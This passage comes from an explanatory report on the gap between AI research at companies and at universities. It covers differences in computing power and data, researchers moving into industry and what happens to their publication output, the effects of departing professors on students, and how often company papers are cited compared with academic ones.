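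Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that firms may have moved researchers into AI from other areas of computer science, which would lower the comparison group's paper counts and exaggerate the effect. The estimates also adjust for the size of each conference, and AI conferences grew enormously. A loss of 14 papers therefore means 14 fewer than expected at a conference of that size, so a university could publish more than it did before 2012 and still be counted as losing papers. Ahmed and Wahed call what happened to lower-ranked universities "crowding out", which suggests that firms took places from them, but the data do not establish this.

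### How academic work changed

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that academic labs built about 65% of the notable models that used the most computing power in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. The largest language-style model from an academic-led team, which learned from protein sequences, used less than 1% of the computing power behind industry's largest, even though it was trained on a US national laboratory's supercomputers.

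The gap was smaller in ordinary research papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best academic set-up, so a well-funded university could match many of the others.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the share of papers by purely academic teams tended to fall in areas of machine learning where compute needs appeared to grow, particularly in language research. They estimated those needs by counting compute-related words in about 1.2 million abstracts from 25 areas between 2012 and 2021. The measure is rough because the word list includes "memory", "size" and "days" as well as "GPU" and "trillion". Companies can also be drawn to an area because it is profitable, whether or not it needs expensive compute.

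Academics began to study models that companies had trained. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that others could download. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, nearly 3% of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that this leaves fewer independent researchers able to check the most powerful systems, because companies decide which models outsiders may examine.

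Lack of money is only one proposed explanation for the gap in computing power between firms and universities. Large clusters also need engineers to keep them running, and a PhD student working alone cannot easily replace them. Academics also have wider interests than firms. A small improvement in a well-explored area may matter a lot to a company but very little to a scientist, so some of the gap exists because academics choose different research, not because they lack access.

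### The hardware academics have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computing power available to them (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower.

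Respondents complained about more than the number of chips. One reported waiting two or three days for a turn. Forty-one percent said that their cluster could not run a job across several machines, which rules out many larger models even where there are enough chips. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer.

Fifty volunteers recruited through social media and word of mouth are a weak sample, and researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs in published papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

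Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and company papers in the number of GPUs used. This seems to contradict the idea of a divide, but only about one paper in six stated a number. They also classified each paper by its senior author alone, so a paper with a professor as senior author counts as academic even if its experiments ran on a company's cluster. When they surveyed authors, 46% said they had used more GPUs than their papers indicated.

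More recent papers suggest that academics' hardware is improving, but they do not show that the gap with industry has closed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading language conferences. The median set-up rose from about 91 trillion calculations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly the capacity of four A100s. Most of the increase came from newer chips and from groups of three to eight GPUs. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more. Papers with company authors still reported more powerful hardware than others. These figures cover only the minority of papers that named both the chip and the quantity, and they do not measure how long the chips were used.

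In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, four A100s trained most models in roughly the same time as two H100s. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were therefore about a million times what a typical academic could use. The gap between individual researchers was smaller, because about half of OpenAI's compute was serving customers and thousands of employees shared the rest. But even a researcher with 0.001% of the total would have had the equivalent of 17 H100s, several times the academic norm.

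American academics may also find it harder to pay for improvements. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year. The success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%. Spending has grown at the best-funded departments but barely changed at the poorer ones.

### Data is a different kind of advantage

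A university given $300 million could buy chips, but not the records of what people type into Google. Data also costs almost nothing to copy, so once somebody releases a data set, everyone can use it, whereas two people cannot use all of the same chip at once.

Public data therefore does much to narrow the gap between universities and firms. AlexNet, whose success drew many companies into deep learning, was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that academics had assembled and shared.

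In *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020), Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel explain that rise mainly by data, which they call a strategic resource. A company with data that its rivals cannot get can publish a method and still profit from it, because the rivals can copy only the method. This partly answers Arrow's worry that firms would neglect research because others could use the results for free. This strategy works best when the method is of limited use without the data, which is probably truer of product recommendations than of general techniques for training neural networks.

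Exclusive data is also a problem for science, because other researchers cannot repeat the work. *Use of exclusive data for corporate research on machine learning* (*Technology in Society*, 2025) treats such data as a concern for competition policy as well as innovation.

Companies' most distinctive data comes from their products. Every time someone uses a search engine or a chatbot, the company can record the request, the answer and what the person did next. A user who clicks the third result, rephrases a question or corrects a piece of code has in effect labelled an example for free. Companies can also change the product for some users and compare the outcomes with those for other users.

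Suppose 10% of users click on a suggestion, and a researcher wants to know whether a new model raises that to 10.1%. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment needs about 1.4 million people in each group. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so it could run the test on 0.3% of its users. A university that recruited 1,000 volunteers could reliably detect only a change of about 5 percentage points or more. It would miss nearly all the small improvements that together make a product better.

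Usage logs have limits as scientific evidence. They cover only the people who chose the product, and a click does not prove that an answer was true or useful. Privacy law and users' expectations also restrict what companies may do with these logs. Public text collections are good enough for many questions about how models work.

However, public text may become less effective at narrowing the gap between firms and universities. Stanford HAI cites projections from Epoch AI that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have responded by buying access to private sources. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from *The New York Times* for training, and Meta was reportedly in talks with news organisations that summer. If developers increasingly have to pay for good text, access to data will start to depend on money, as access to compute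 does.

Careful data selection can make up for some of the shortage. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained its Olmo 3 models on far less text than other leading models, after removing duplicates and selecting for quality. Stanford HAI describes one 32-billion-parameter version as comparable on several tests to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Olmo 3's results are remarkable for a model about a hundredth of the size, but "comparable" is generous for at least one test. On a high-school mathematics contest, Stanford HAI's own chart shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%.

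Existing models can produce artificial text cheaply. Mixing it with real text can make early training five to ten times as fast, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Artificial text is more useful in later stages, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

### Borrowing a company's model

Scarce compute has not kept universities out of research on large models. Many academics avoid the cost of training by starting from an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most used in the papers they studied. Academic senior authors produced 4,851 of those papers and company authors 1,425.

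Access to computing power has affected which parts of AI research universities do. Nearly half of the papers were about how finished models behave when people use them, and another 36% adapted existing models. Only 13% dealt with initial training, which needs significantly more GPUs. A researcher with Llama can probe its inner workings or teach it a new task, but would have to train another model to find out what different training text would have changed.

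Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field can lose. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and researchers credited much of its success to a particular training objective. Better-controlled experiments later showed that the objective deserved less credit, but they took about two years to appear. Somebody might have noticed the mistake sooner if more groups had been able to train such models.

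Open weights also depend on companies being willing to keep releasing them. In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models through online services they control, the most common method. Unrestricted open weights came second.

### Cheap experiments

Training from scratch is sometimes more feasible for universities than academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues tested how long it would take to reproduce several well-known models on university hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. With standard software settings, training it on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days. Khandelwal's team cut that to 18 days by searching through combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques, without changing the training recipe.

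They estimated how long each job would take by timing a few steps and multiplying, so the figures leave out crashes, queues and mistakes. Training time also grows quickly with model size. On the same four chips, the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days to train, longer than many research projects last.

Money and time can substitute for each other up to a point. A machine with four H100s costs about $130,000 and could train Pythia-1B in 8 days, while one with two gaming GPUs costs about $4,000 and would take 108 days. Either machine can do the job, though the choice is awkward for a student with a deadline. But nobody can reproduce a frontier model on two gaming GPUs, however long they wait.

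Small experiments are most useful when their results carry over to larger models. Findings about prediction error often do, so a new training method that helps at three different small sizes is worth taking seriously. But researchers cannot use small models to study an ability that only large models have. Chen and colleagues also found only a weak link between a paper's reported hardware and its citations, so a paper that used modest equipment can still be widely cited.

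If about 90% of a leading lab's research compute goes to things other than final training runs, a group that already knows which ideas worked can also skip much of that computation. Epoch AI makes this point about rival companies, but it applies to universities too, as long as the leading labs reveal what worked.

### Public computing programmes

Governments can also buy compute for researchers. The largest American effort specifically for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which provides access to computers, data and software. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

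OpenAI plans to spend an average of about $35 million on compute every six hours in 2026. The comparison gives a sense of how little public money is available, though it is imperfect because the award pays for a centre to run the programme rather than for chips, and academics do not have to serve a billion customers. An older NSF programme called ACCESS, which allocates supercomputer time for all kinds of science, has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current funding ends in 2027.

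Some European countries have given researchers more hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss initiative with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. JUPITER, a European supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 chips of the same generation, and Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened the same year, has 5,448. Together the three have about 40,000 chips, roughly 2% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and climate scientists, physicists and others also want time on them. Still, a few thousand of these chips could train a respectable model in a month, which is far more than any of the researchers with four GPUs could attempt.

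Public computing power does not automatically reach the universities that need it most. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities were about 71% of the users of America's shared national systems and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that poorer universities have less of the time and expertise needed to apply. The lower-ranked institutions that lost ground in Ahmed and Wahed's data may therefore be the last to benefit.

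## Why do AI researchers move to firms, and what happens to their output?

Academics who need more computing power than they can borrow can take a job at a company that has it, usually for higher pay. Until recently it was hard to tell how many did so or what they published afterwards, because most studies tracked researchers through the affiliations on their papers.

### Following people instead of papers

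Studies that use the affiliations on papers to identify moves miss university researchers who stop publishing when they join a company. Such a researcher's last paper still lists her university, so she is never counted as having moved. Because the missing movers are those whose output falls most, these studies make movers as a group look more productive than they are.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, got around this with American payroll records. Employers report their workers' pay to state unemployment insurance programmes every quarter, and the US Census Bureau combines the reports into a database that covers more than 95% of private-sector jobs. The hard part is connecting a paper to the right person, since a paper gives little more than a name and an institution. Akcigit's team did it in three steps:

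1. Search for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. There may be several.
2. Find that institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers.
3. Keep the person whom the institution employed within two years of the paper's publication.

If three people called David Chen live near Pittsburgh, for example, the payroll records can show which of them worked for Carnegie Mellon University when the paper came out. The procedure found a match for 63% of the author-paper pairs.

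This let Akcigit and colleagues track the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing. But researchers drop out of the records when they leave for a company abroad, and some PhD students never appear because unemployment insurance does not cover their stipends.

Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Industry here means any employer except higher education institutions and a few kinds of training school, so it includes hospitals. A person counts as a researcher from their first paper onward, so a software engineer who published once as a student still counts ten years later. These broad definitions help to explain why industry had more than two thirds of the researchers but only 32% of the AI papers, up from 27% at the start of the period.

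### Who leaves

Young researchers leave academia most often. In 2021, 6.6% of AI academics under 40 moved to industry, up from 4.4% in 2010. The rate among older academics was about 1%. Men are also more likely to leave than women, and as a result academia has come to have a larger share of women than industry. Industry's share was slightly higher at first, but by about 2020 women made up 29% of AI researchers in academia and 23% in industry.

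In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) studied which academics move to companies. They followed about 60,000 AI researchers through their papers and found 4,751 who switched from a university to a company. They used a survival model to estimate how each characteristic of researchers still in academia changes their chance of leaving in a given year.

Highly cited academics were more likely to leave for companies. Among academics with similar citation counts, those who wrote more papers were less likely to leave, which suggests that companies look for influential work more than for volume. Researchers who had published on deep learning that year were 76% more likely to leave than others of the same seniority, gender and field. The difference shrank to 19% after also controlling for citations, output and collaborators. Much of the apparent demand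 for deep-learning specialists may therefore have been demand for highly cited people, many of whom worked on deep learning.

Companies also recruited heavily from elite universities. About a quarter of job moves by AI researchers at five top-ranked institutions were to industry, and Google was a leading destination.

A later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), again found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to firms. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite its estimate that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to leave in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This estimate comes from a model and compares groups that differ in both career length and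 citations, so it does not mean that young researchers in general are 100 times more likely to leave.

Many researchers go into industry without first holding an academic job. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to their online professional profiles and followed about 150,000 of them. Three years after finishing a PhD, 39% of the 2005 graduates were in industry, compared with 53% of the 2020 graduates. The share at six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track jobs, the junior posts that can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

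Some of that fall could be because universities produced more PhDs than professorships. But the shift was at least as strong among graduates of the top 50 departments, who had the best chance of an academic job, so companies were probably not hiring only people whom universities had turned down.

### Does a published paper get its author hired?

Researchers who publish at AI conferences are more likely to join a top firm. People at other companies are roughly twice as likely to move to one in a given year if they published an AI paper the year before. The firms may be reading the papers and making offers, or people who already want to work at a firm such as Google may be choosing to write the kind of paper it values.

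Miserocchi and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine-learning meetings. Since 2017 ICLR has published every submission, including rejected papers, with its referees' scores. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and a 6 means "marginally accept". ICLR rejects most papers that average below 5 and accepts more than 80% of those above 6.5, but between those scores the decision depends a good deal on the editor. When NeurIPS organisers sent some papers through review twice in 2014, the second editor rejected about 60% of those the first had accepted.

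Authors whose papers fall just above or just below the acceptance cutoff may differ mainly in luck. If those just above it are more likely to join a top firm, publication itself is probably the reason.

The study covers nearly 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work at a top firm. Comparing accepted and rejected authors directly would be unfair, because the most common score on an accepted author's paper averaged 6.3, against 4.0 for a rejected author's. Miserocchi's team therefore weighted each rejected author by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated chance of acceptance for somebody with the same scores, background and job history. A rejected author with a 75% chance gets a weight of 3 (0.75/0.25), while one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25 (0.2/0.8). The team chose the weights so that the two groups had the same average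 on each of these characteristics.

They then compared how much each group changed, adjusting for general trends. The share working at a top firm rose by about 3.5 percentage points among the reweighted rejected authors and 7.9 points among the accepted ones. The difference of 4.4 points is the estimated effect of having the paper accepted. The estimated effect was about 3 points after one year and nearly 7 after three.

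Students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) gained the most, at 9.4 points after three years. In this group, acceptance made men more likely to join a top firm but had no clear effect on their academic prospects. It gave women no lasting advantage at top firms, but raised their chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 points within two years.

The comparison is good but not perfect. After the weighting, accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average, so some difference in quality remained. Part of the effect could also come from authors meeting recruiters at the conference, where companies pay up to $100,000 to sponsor and recruit. That part seems small, since students and postdocs with accepted papers were only about one percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year, and no more likely to join companies that had sponsored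 only the year before or the year after.

The result suggests that top firms rely on academic peer review to find staff. It says less about why the researchers accept.

### Pay or computing power?

Akcigit and colleagues found that pay in academia and industry diverged after about 2012, especially among the highest paid. Their figures are in 2015 dollars and show roughly how much a researcher had to earn to be in the top 1% or 10%.

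| Group of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1%, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10%, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10%, academia | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay gap at the top 1% grew about fivefold among AI researchers, from $294,000 to $1.5 million, compared with about 75% among scientists of all kinds. The industry figures are too low because they leave out unexercised stock options and any gains on shares.

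Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier and Sanders. Per year, that is more than twenty times the 2021 top-1% figure, even after adjusting for inflation. But the researcher had co-founded a start-up, and offers like this one are better evidence of competition between companies than of why a postdoc leaves a university.

Ordinary academics also earn more after moving to industry. Three years after the move, AI academics earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had grown like that of academics who changed universities. The premium across all the sciences was 23%.

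The evidence that computing power motivates these moves is more indirect. Hinton gave it as a reason for joining Google, and a researcher who wants to train large models has few other places to go. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Afterwards, the yearly rate at which young academics moved to companies with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to all other employers stayed flat. Akcigit's team point out that the big technology companies had the hardware and data to exploit the transformer.

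They also had the most money, so this pattern fits either motive. Some of the rise may also be due to reclassification. Google, founded in 1998, reached the 20-year threshold in 2018, which could have moved its new recruits from one category to the other without any change in behaviour.

None of these studies can separate pay from computing power as a motive for moving. Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge that they had no salary data, while Akcigit's team had salaries but no measure of the computing power that each job offered. Economists have estimated that researchers accept roughly 20% less pay for the freedom to publish, but nobody seems to have estimated how much salary AI researchers would give up for more computing power.

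Pay is a better documented motive than computing power, and it applies to everyone. Computing power probably matters most to people who cannot do their research without it. The drop from 76% to 19% for deep-learning specialists suggests that it is not the main reason for most moves. Computing power may also help explain why pay is so high, since a good researcher with 10,000 GPUs is worth more to an employer than one with four.

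### Fewer papers, more patents

Akcigit and colleagues measured what happens to researchers' output by comparing academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same period. Both groups had chosen to change jobs and had the disruption of starting a new one. Their output had followed similar trends before the move.

Three years after the move, researchers in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison implied, and had 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because university researchers rarely patent. Before the move, the average was 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the percentages to those averages gives about 0.74 papers and 0.38 patents a year, so the typical mover lost roughly four papers for each patent gained.

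The estimate for patents is also very uncertain. Its 95% range runs from about twice the original rate to 18 times it, while the range for papers is a drop of 57% to 71%. Movers almost certainly patent more, but the 530% figure is only a rough estimate of the increase.

Akcigit's team interpret the change as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. That is plausible, but the records contain only papers, patents and pay. Someone who publishes less may be doing research that the employer keeps secret, or may have stopped doing research to manage a team or build a product.

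Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in a different group. They compared researchers who joined one of the six top firms with others who took tenure-track jobs, from five years before the move to five years after.

| Study and type of paper | Papers per person per year before the move | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues, all papers | 2.09 | −65% after three years |
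| Miserocchi and colleagues, all computer science | 0.50 | −57% after five years |
| Miserocchi and colleagues, AI | 0.21 | −46% after five years |
| Miserocchi and colleagues, other computer science | 0.28 | −65% after five years |

The starting levels differ mostly because Miserocchi's team counted only papers at major computer science conferences, while Akcigit's team counted every kind of publication. Payroll records and online profiles give reassuringly similar percentages.

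### A thousand missing AI papers a year

From these declines, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public record loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in the rest of computer science, because researchers choose top firms over academic jobs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they appear to have multiplied the loss per person by the number of people who moved. Five years after joining a top firm, a researcher publishes 0.099 fewer AI papers a year and 0.183 fewer papers in other areas than the comparison group would suggest. They do not state how many people moved, but dividing each total by the loss per person gives about 10,600 for AI and 10,800 for the other areas.

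They also warn that the estimated 46% drop in AI papers could be too high or too low. Future recruits to top firms were publishing more and more AI papers in the years before they moved. If they were working unusually hard to get hired, their output would have fallen back anyway, and the estimate is too high. If they were getting better at research, they would have published even more had they stayed at a university, and the estimate is too low. The problem is smaller in other areas of computer science, where the two groups had similar trends before the move, so the estimated 65% drop there is easier to trust.

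The calculation has two further weaknesses, both of which make the estimate too high. It assumes that everyone who joined a top firm could have had a tenure-track job instead. Universities have a limited number of these jobs, and if 10,000 more people had competed for them, many would have ended up elsewhere. The calculation also seems to count each author's papers separately. When two colleagues who might have written a paper together both join Google, it records two missing papers, and when only one of them joins, it still records one, even though the other may write the paper anyway. On the other hand, the calculation covers only 150,000 of the nearly 900,000 authors in the conference records, and its list of top firms leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and every start-up.

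A loss in the hundreds or low thousands a year seems believable, against the roughly 12,000 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024.

### The papers that movers still write

Academics who move to firms publish fewer papers, and studies disagree on whether those papers are better. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each academic who moved with a similar one who stayed, and ranked researchers by the citations they received each year. Movers at first rose about 8 percentile points relative to their matches. They then lost about 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would take ten years or a little more to disappear. In the 2025 paper, the researchers report that movers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact.

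Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, meaning one in the top tenth by citations over three years. Five years after the move, their chance of doing so in a given year was about 50% higher relative to the comparison group, equivalent to a rise from 0.8% to 1.2%. In other areas of computer science, their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by about a quarter. They were also 11 percentage points less likely to publish anything that anyone cited, from a starting point of 26%.

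These findings can be reconciled. A company may allow or encourage its staff to publish a few major AI results while keeping most of their other work internal. Its researchers would then produce more highly cited papers but fewer papers overall, and an average could rise or fall depending on how those who publish nothing are counted. Studies based on papers also miss researchers who stop publishing after they move, which probably makes the early rise in citations look larger than it was.

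Researchers who were already highly cited were more likely to move to companies, so companies would have highly cited papers even if moving did not improve anyone's work.

### What students lose

When a professor leaves, the university also loses a teacher. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded AI start-ups. They then examined whether students at the affected universities went on to found AI companies, using 504 founders who had graduated between 2010 and 2018.

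Fewer graduates founded AI companies when more tenured professors had left their university four to six years before graduation. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures, a typical difference between more and less affected classes, was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders. Those founders also raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation and departures of professors without tenure had no significant effect.

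Gofman and Jin think the students had learned less about AI. A professor who leaves four to six years before a student graduates has often gone before the student arrives, while one who leaves later has already taught the student something. The effect was strongest for master's and PhD students and for departures of deep-learning professors, as one would expect if the students lacked advanced knowledge.

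They tested several other explanations:

- The university might have been in decline generally. But its graduates founded as many other information technology companies as before.
- The local economy might have weakened. But 87% of the founders set up in a different city.
- The best students might have gone elsewhere. But winners of prestigious AI fellowships kept enrolling.
- Professors might have hired their best students. In that case departures shortly before graduation should have mattered most, and they had no significant effect.

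The tests are fairly strong evidence that the departures did some harm, but how much is less certain because there were so few founders. The 504 founders came from 84 universities over nine years, or two founders every three years at the average university, and a 5% drop from that is hard to measure precisely. Founding a start-up is also only one way for students to use what they learn, and these results would not include a student who became an excellent researcher at someone else's company.

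### Does "brain drain" describe it?

American universities have gained AI researchers overall, despite the drain to industry. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 3,800 in the early 2000s and 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500, so the universities' share fell. However, the academic count includes PhD students and part-time teachers, so it could hide a shortage of professors.

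Not everyone who moves to industry stays there, although the term also implies that they do. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry within five years. Some of the rest may have left American payrolls instead of returning to a university. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a steady flow from companies to universities, though it was smaller than the flow in the other direction.

Other researchers work with companies without leaving academia, such as those Yue found publishing with both university and company teams. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of AI academics had a second job outside higher education, up from 9.9% before. That is below the 12.8% for university employees in general, but the figures come from payroll records, which miss most consulting, a common way for professors to work with companies.

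Dual appointments can still harm a university, because a professor who spends four days a week at a company has less time for students. Gofman and Jin count partial departures along with full ones but do not show whether the partial ones do less harm.

"Brain drain" best describes the departure of tenured deep-learning professors from leading departments, because they are hard to replace and their students seem to suffer when they go. Such departures are few. Even counting AI professors of every kind, there were 211, or about 14 a year. Most of the people who move are much younger, and many are students or postdocs who would soon have needed another job anyway.

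## Are papers from firms cited more, and do they redirect the field?

Company papers have been cited more than other papers since about 2013, as one would expect given that companies tend to recruit academics whose work already attracts many citations. The gap is several-fold when studies compare averages, but much smaller when they compare typical papers. It is less clear whether company papers also change the direction of the field, and attempts to measure this have produced opposite results.

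### The size of the gap

Färber and Tampakis found the largest difference when they used Microsoft Academic Graph to compare journal and conference papers published since 2012. About 72,000 were academic papers, 3,800 were academic-company hybrids and 1,500 were company-only papers. By July 2021, the company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations, the hybrids about 70 and the academic papers 17.2.

This gap was new, as papers from 2012 had almost the same average in all three groups. Papers from 2015 averaged about 300 citations for companies, 200 for hybrids and 21 for universities. The late start may explain why Hartmann and Henkel found no gap in their 2020 study of 15,000 papers from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016. Färber and Tampakis point out that that study's data come mainly from before 2012. Such a gap seems unusual outside AI. In electrical engineering, company papers averaged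 7.4 citations and academic papers 8.3.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used the same database but only conference papers, from 1995 to 2020. It counted a paper as a hit if its citations over five years put it in the top tenth of its year. Among papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely to be hits than those by university-only teams. Teams with members from both were the most likely to produce hits.

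Liang's team also compared the logarithm of each paper's citations over three years. On that scale, company papers had roughly 30% more citations than academic papers, and 20% more after adjustment for team size, field, and the authors' experience and h-index. A logarithm shrinks large numbers the most, so going from 10 citations to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The companies' lead can therefore be 30% on this scale and fivefold in average citations if a few very highly cited papers account for most of it.

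Company teams also cited other company teams more than expected, which Liang and colleagues call an "industry bubble". This can explain only a limited part of the gap, because company-only teams write a small share of the citing papers.

In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Kenny Chow and Nagi Poon, then students at the University of Hong Kong, used a newer database, OpenAlex, to examine 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. They estimated that a company paper had a 19.3% chance of being among the most-cited 10% of papers from its year, counting citations over five years, compared with 15.4% for a hybrid paper and 9.4% for an academic one. Only some of the 2021 papers had a full five years of citations.

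| Study | Papers | Measure | Company-only papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Färber and Tampakis | Journals and conferences, from 2012 | Mean citations | 83.6 | 17.2 |
| Färber and Tampakis | The same, without Google's papers | Mean citations | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Färber and Tampakis | Five leading AI conferences, from 2012 | Mean citations | 80.1 | 24.3 |
| Färber and Tampakis | Five leading AI conferences, from 2012 | Median citations | 5 | 5 |
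| Chow and Poon | Articles and preprints, 2010–2021 | Chance of reaching the top tenth, adjusted | 19.3% | 9.4% |

### How a few papers raise the average

At the five leading conferences, the median company paper had no more citations than the median academic paper, although the company average was more than three times as high. But Hagendorff and Meding (2021), as reported by Färber and Tampakis, found higher medians for company papers at three leading conferences in every year from 2015 to 2019. Klinger and colleagues found the same for preprints with at least one company author. Lowe Down's *The Rise of Hybrid AI Papers*, a student analysis of OpenAlex, also reports higher medians for both company and hybrid papers. The typical company paper therefore probably has a small citation lead, and none at some conferences.

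Färber and Tampakis's data include far fewer company papers than academic ones, so a single highly cited paper can raise the company average much more. Google's 2018 paper on BERT had more than 15,000 citations, which add 10 to the average for the 1,500 company papers. A 2014 University of Toronto paper on "dropout", a way to stop a neural network from memorising its training examples, had almost 20,000 citations, but they add less than 0.3 to the average for the 72,000 academic papers.

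Classifying one famous paper differently can also change the averages. Google researchers wrote most of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but one of its eight authors, Aidan Gomez, listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation. The paper is therefore a hybrid under a strict definition and an industry paper under a wider one. In a data set the size of Färber and Tampakis's, moving one paper with 20,000 citations from the hybrid group to the company group would raise the company average by about 13 citations and lower the hybrid average by about 5.

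Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80% of all citations to company papers. Google alone wrote 222 of the company-only papers, about one in seven, and these received over 74,000 citations, or about 330 each. Without the three firms, the company average falls to 24.3 citations per paper and the median to 4, compared with 17.2 and 3 for universities. This reduces the companies' lead in average citations from nearly 400% to about 40%.

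Citations to academic papers are much less concentrated than citations to company papers, so removing the best companies and keeping the best universities is less unfair than it may seem. The University of California, Berkeley, had the most citations of any university, at over 53,000, but this was only about 4% of the academic total.

Citations per author differ a good deal even among large AI companies. *Who is leading in AI?* reports 47 for DeepMind, 37 for SenseTime and 26 for Microsoft, and notably fewer for Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. A student choosing an employer, or an official judging a national industry, would learn little from the average for all companies.

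Färber and Tampakis's six-step percentile score limits the effect of the most-cited papers. On this score, academic papers got almost exactly the 1.91 expected by chance, company-only papers 2.34 and hybrids 2.67. A few famous papers therefore don't fully explain companies' lead, but hybrids overtake company-only papers when those famous papers count for less.

### Attention outside academia

Färber and Tampakis also compared how much attention papers received online. They matched about 13,000 papers to Altmetric.com, which tracks mentions of research in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media. Altmetric.com gives each paper a score, in which a newspaper article counts more than a blog post and a blog post more than a tweet. Repeated mentions by one person in the same type of source count once.

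Company papers had an average score of 28.6, compared with 12.9 for hybrids and 12.0 for academic papers. The median was 3 in every group. There were only 294 company papers, and one scored 3,051. Without it, the company average would be about 18.

About 11% of company papers were in the top fifth for both citations and online attention, compared with 6% of academic papers. Färber and Tampakis conclude that company papers are of higher quality, provided they are not much less original or less sound. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a well-known company can get press coverage for an ordinary paper, and that coverage may lead researchers to notice and cite it.

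### Why universities still write most of the top papers

CSET compared machine-learning research at leading American companies and universities, and also found that company papers are cited significantly more. Yet papers by university authors alone have made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited machine-learning papers since 2010. The companies' papers in the top 100 were more often written with universities than by company staff alone.

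Both findings can be true because universities publish far more papers than companies. Färber and Tampakis's data contain nearly 14 academic papers for every paper with a company author. To make up half of the top 100, papers with a company author would have to be nearly 14 times as likely as academic papers to reach it.

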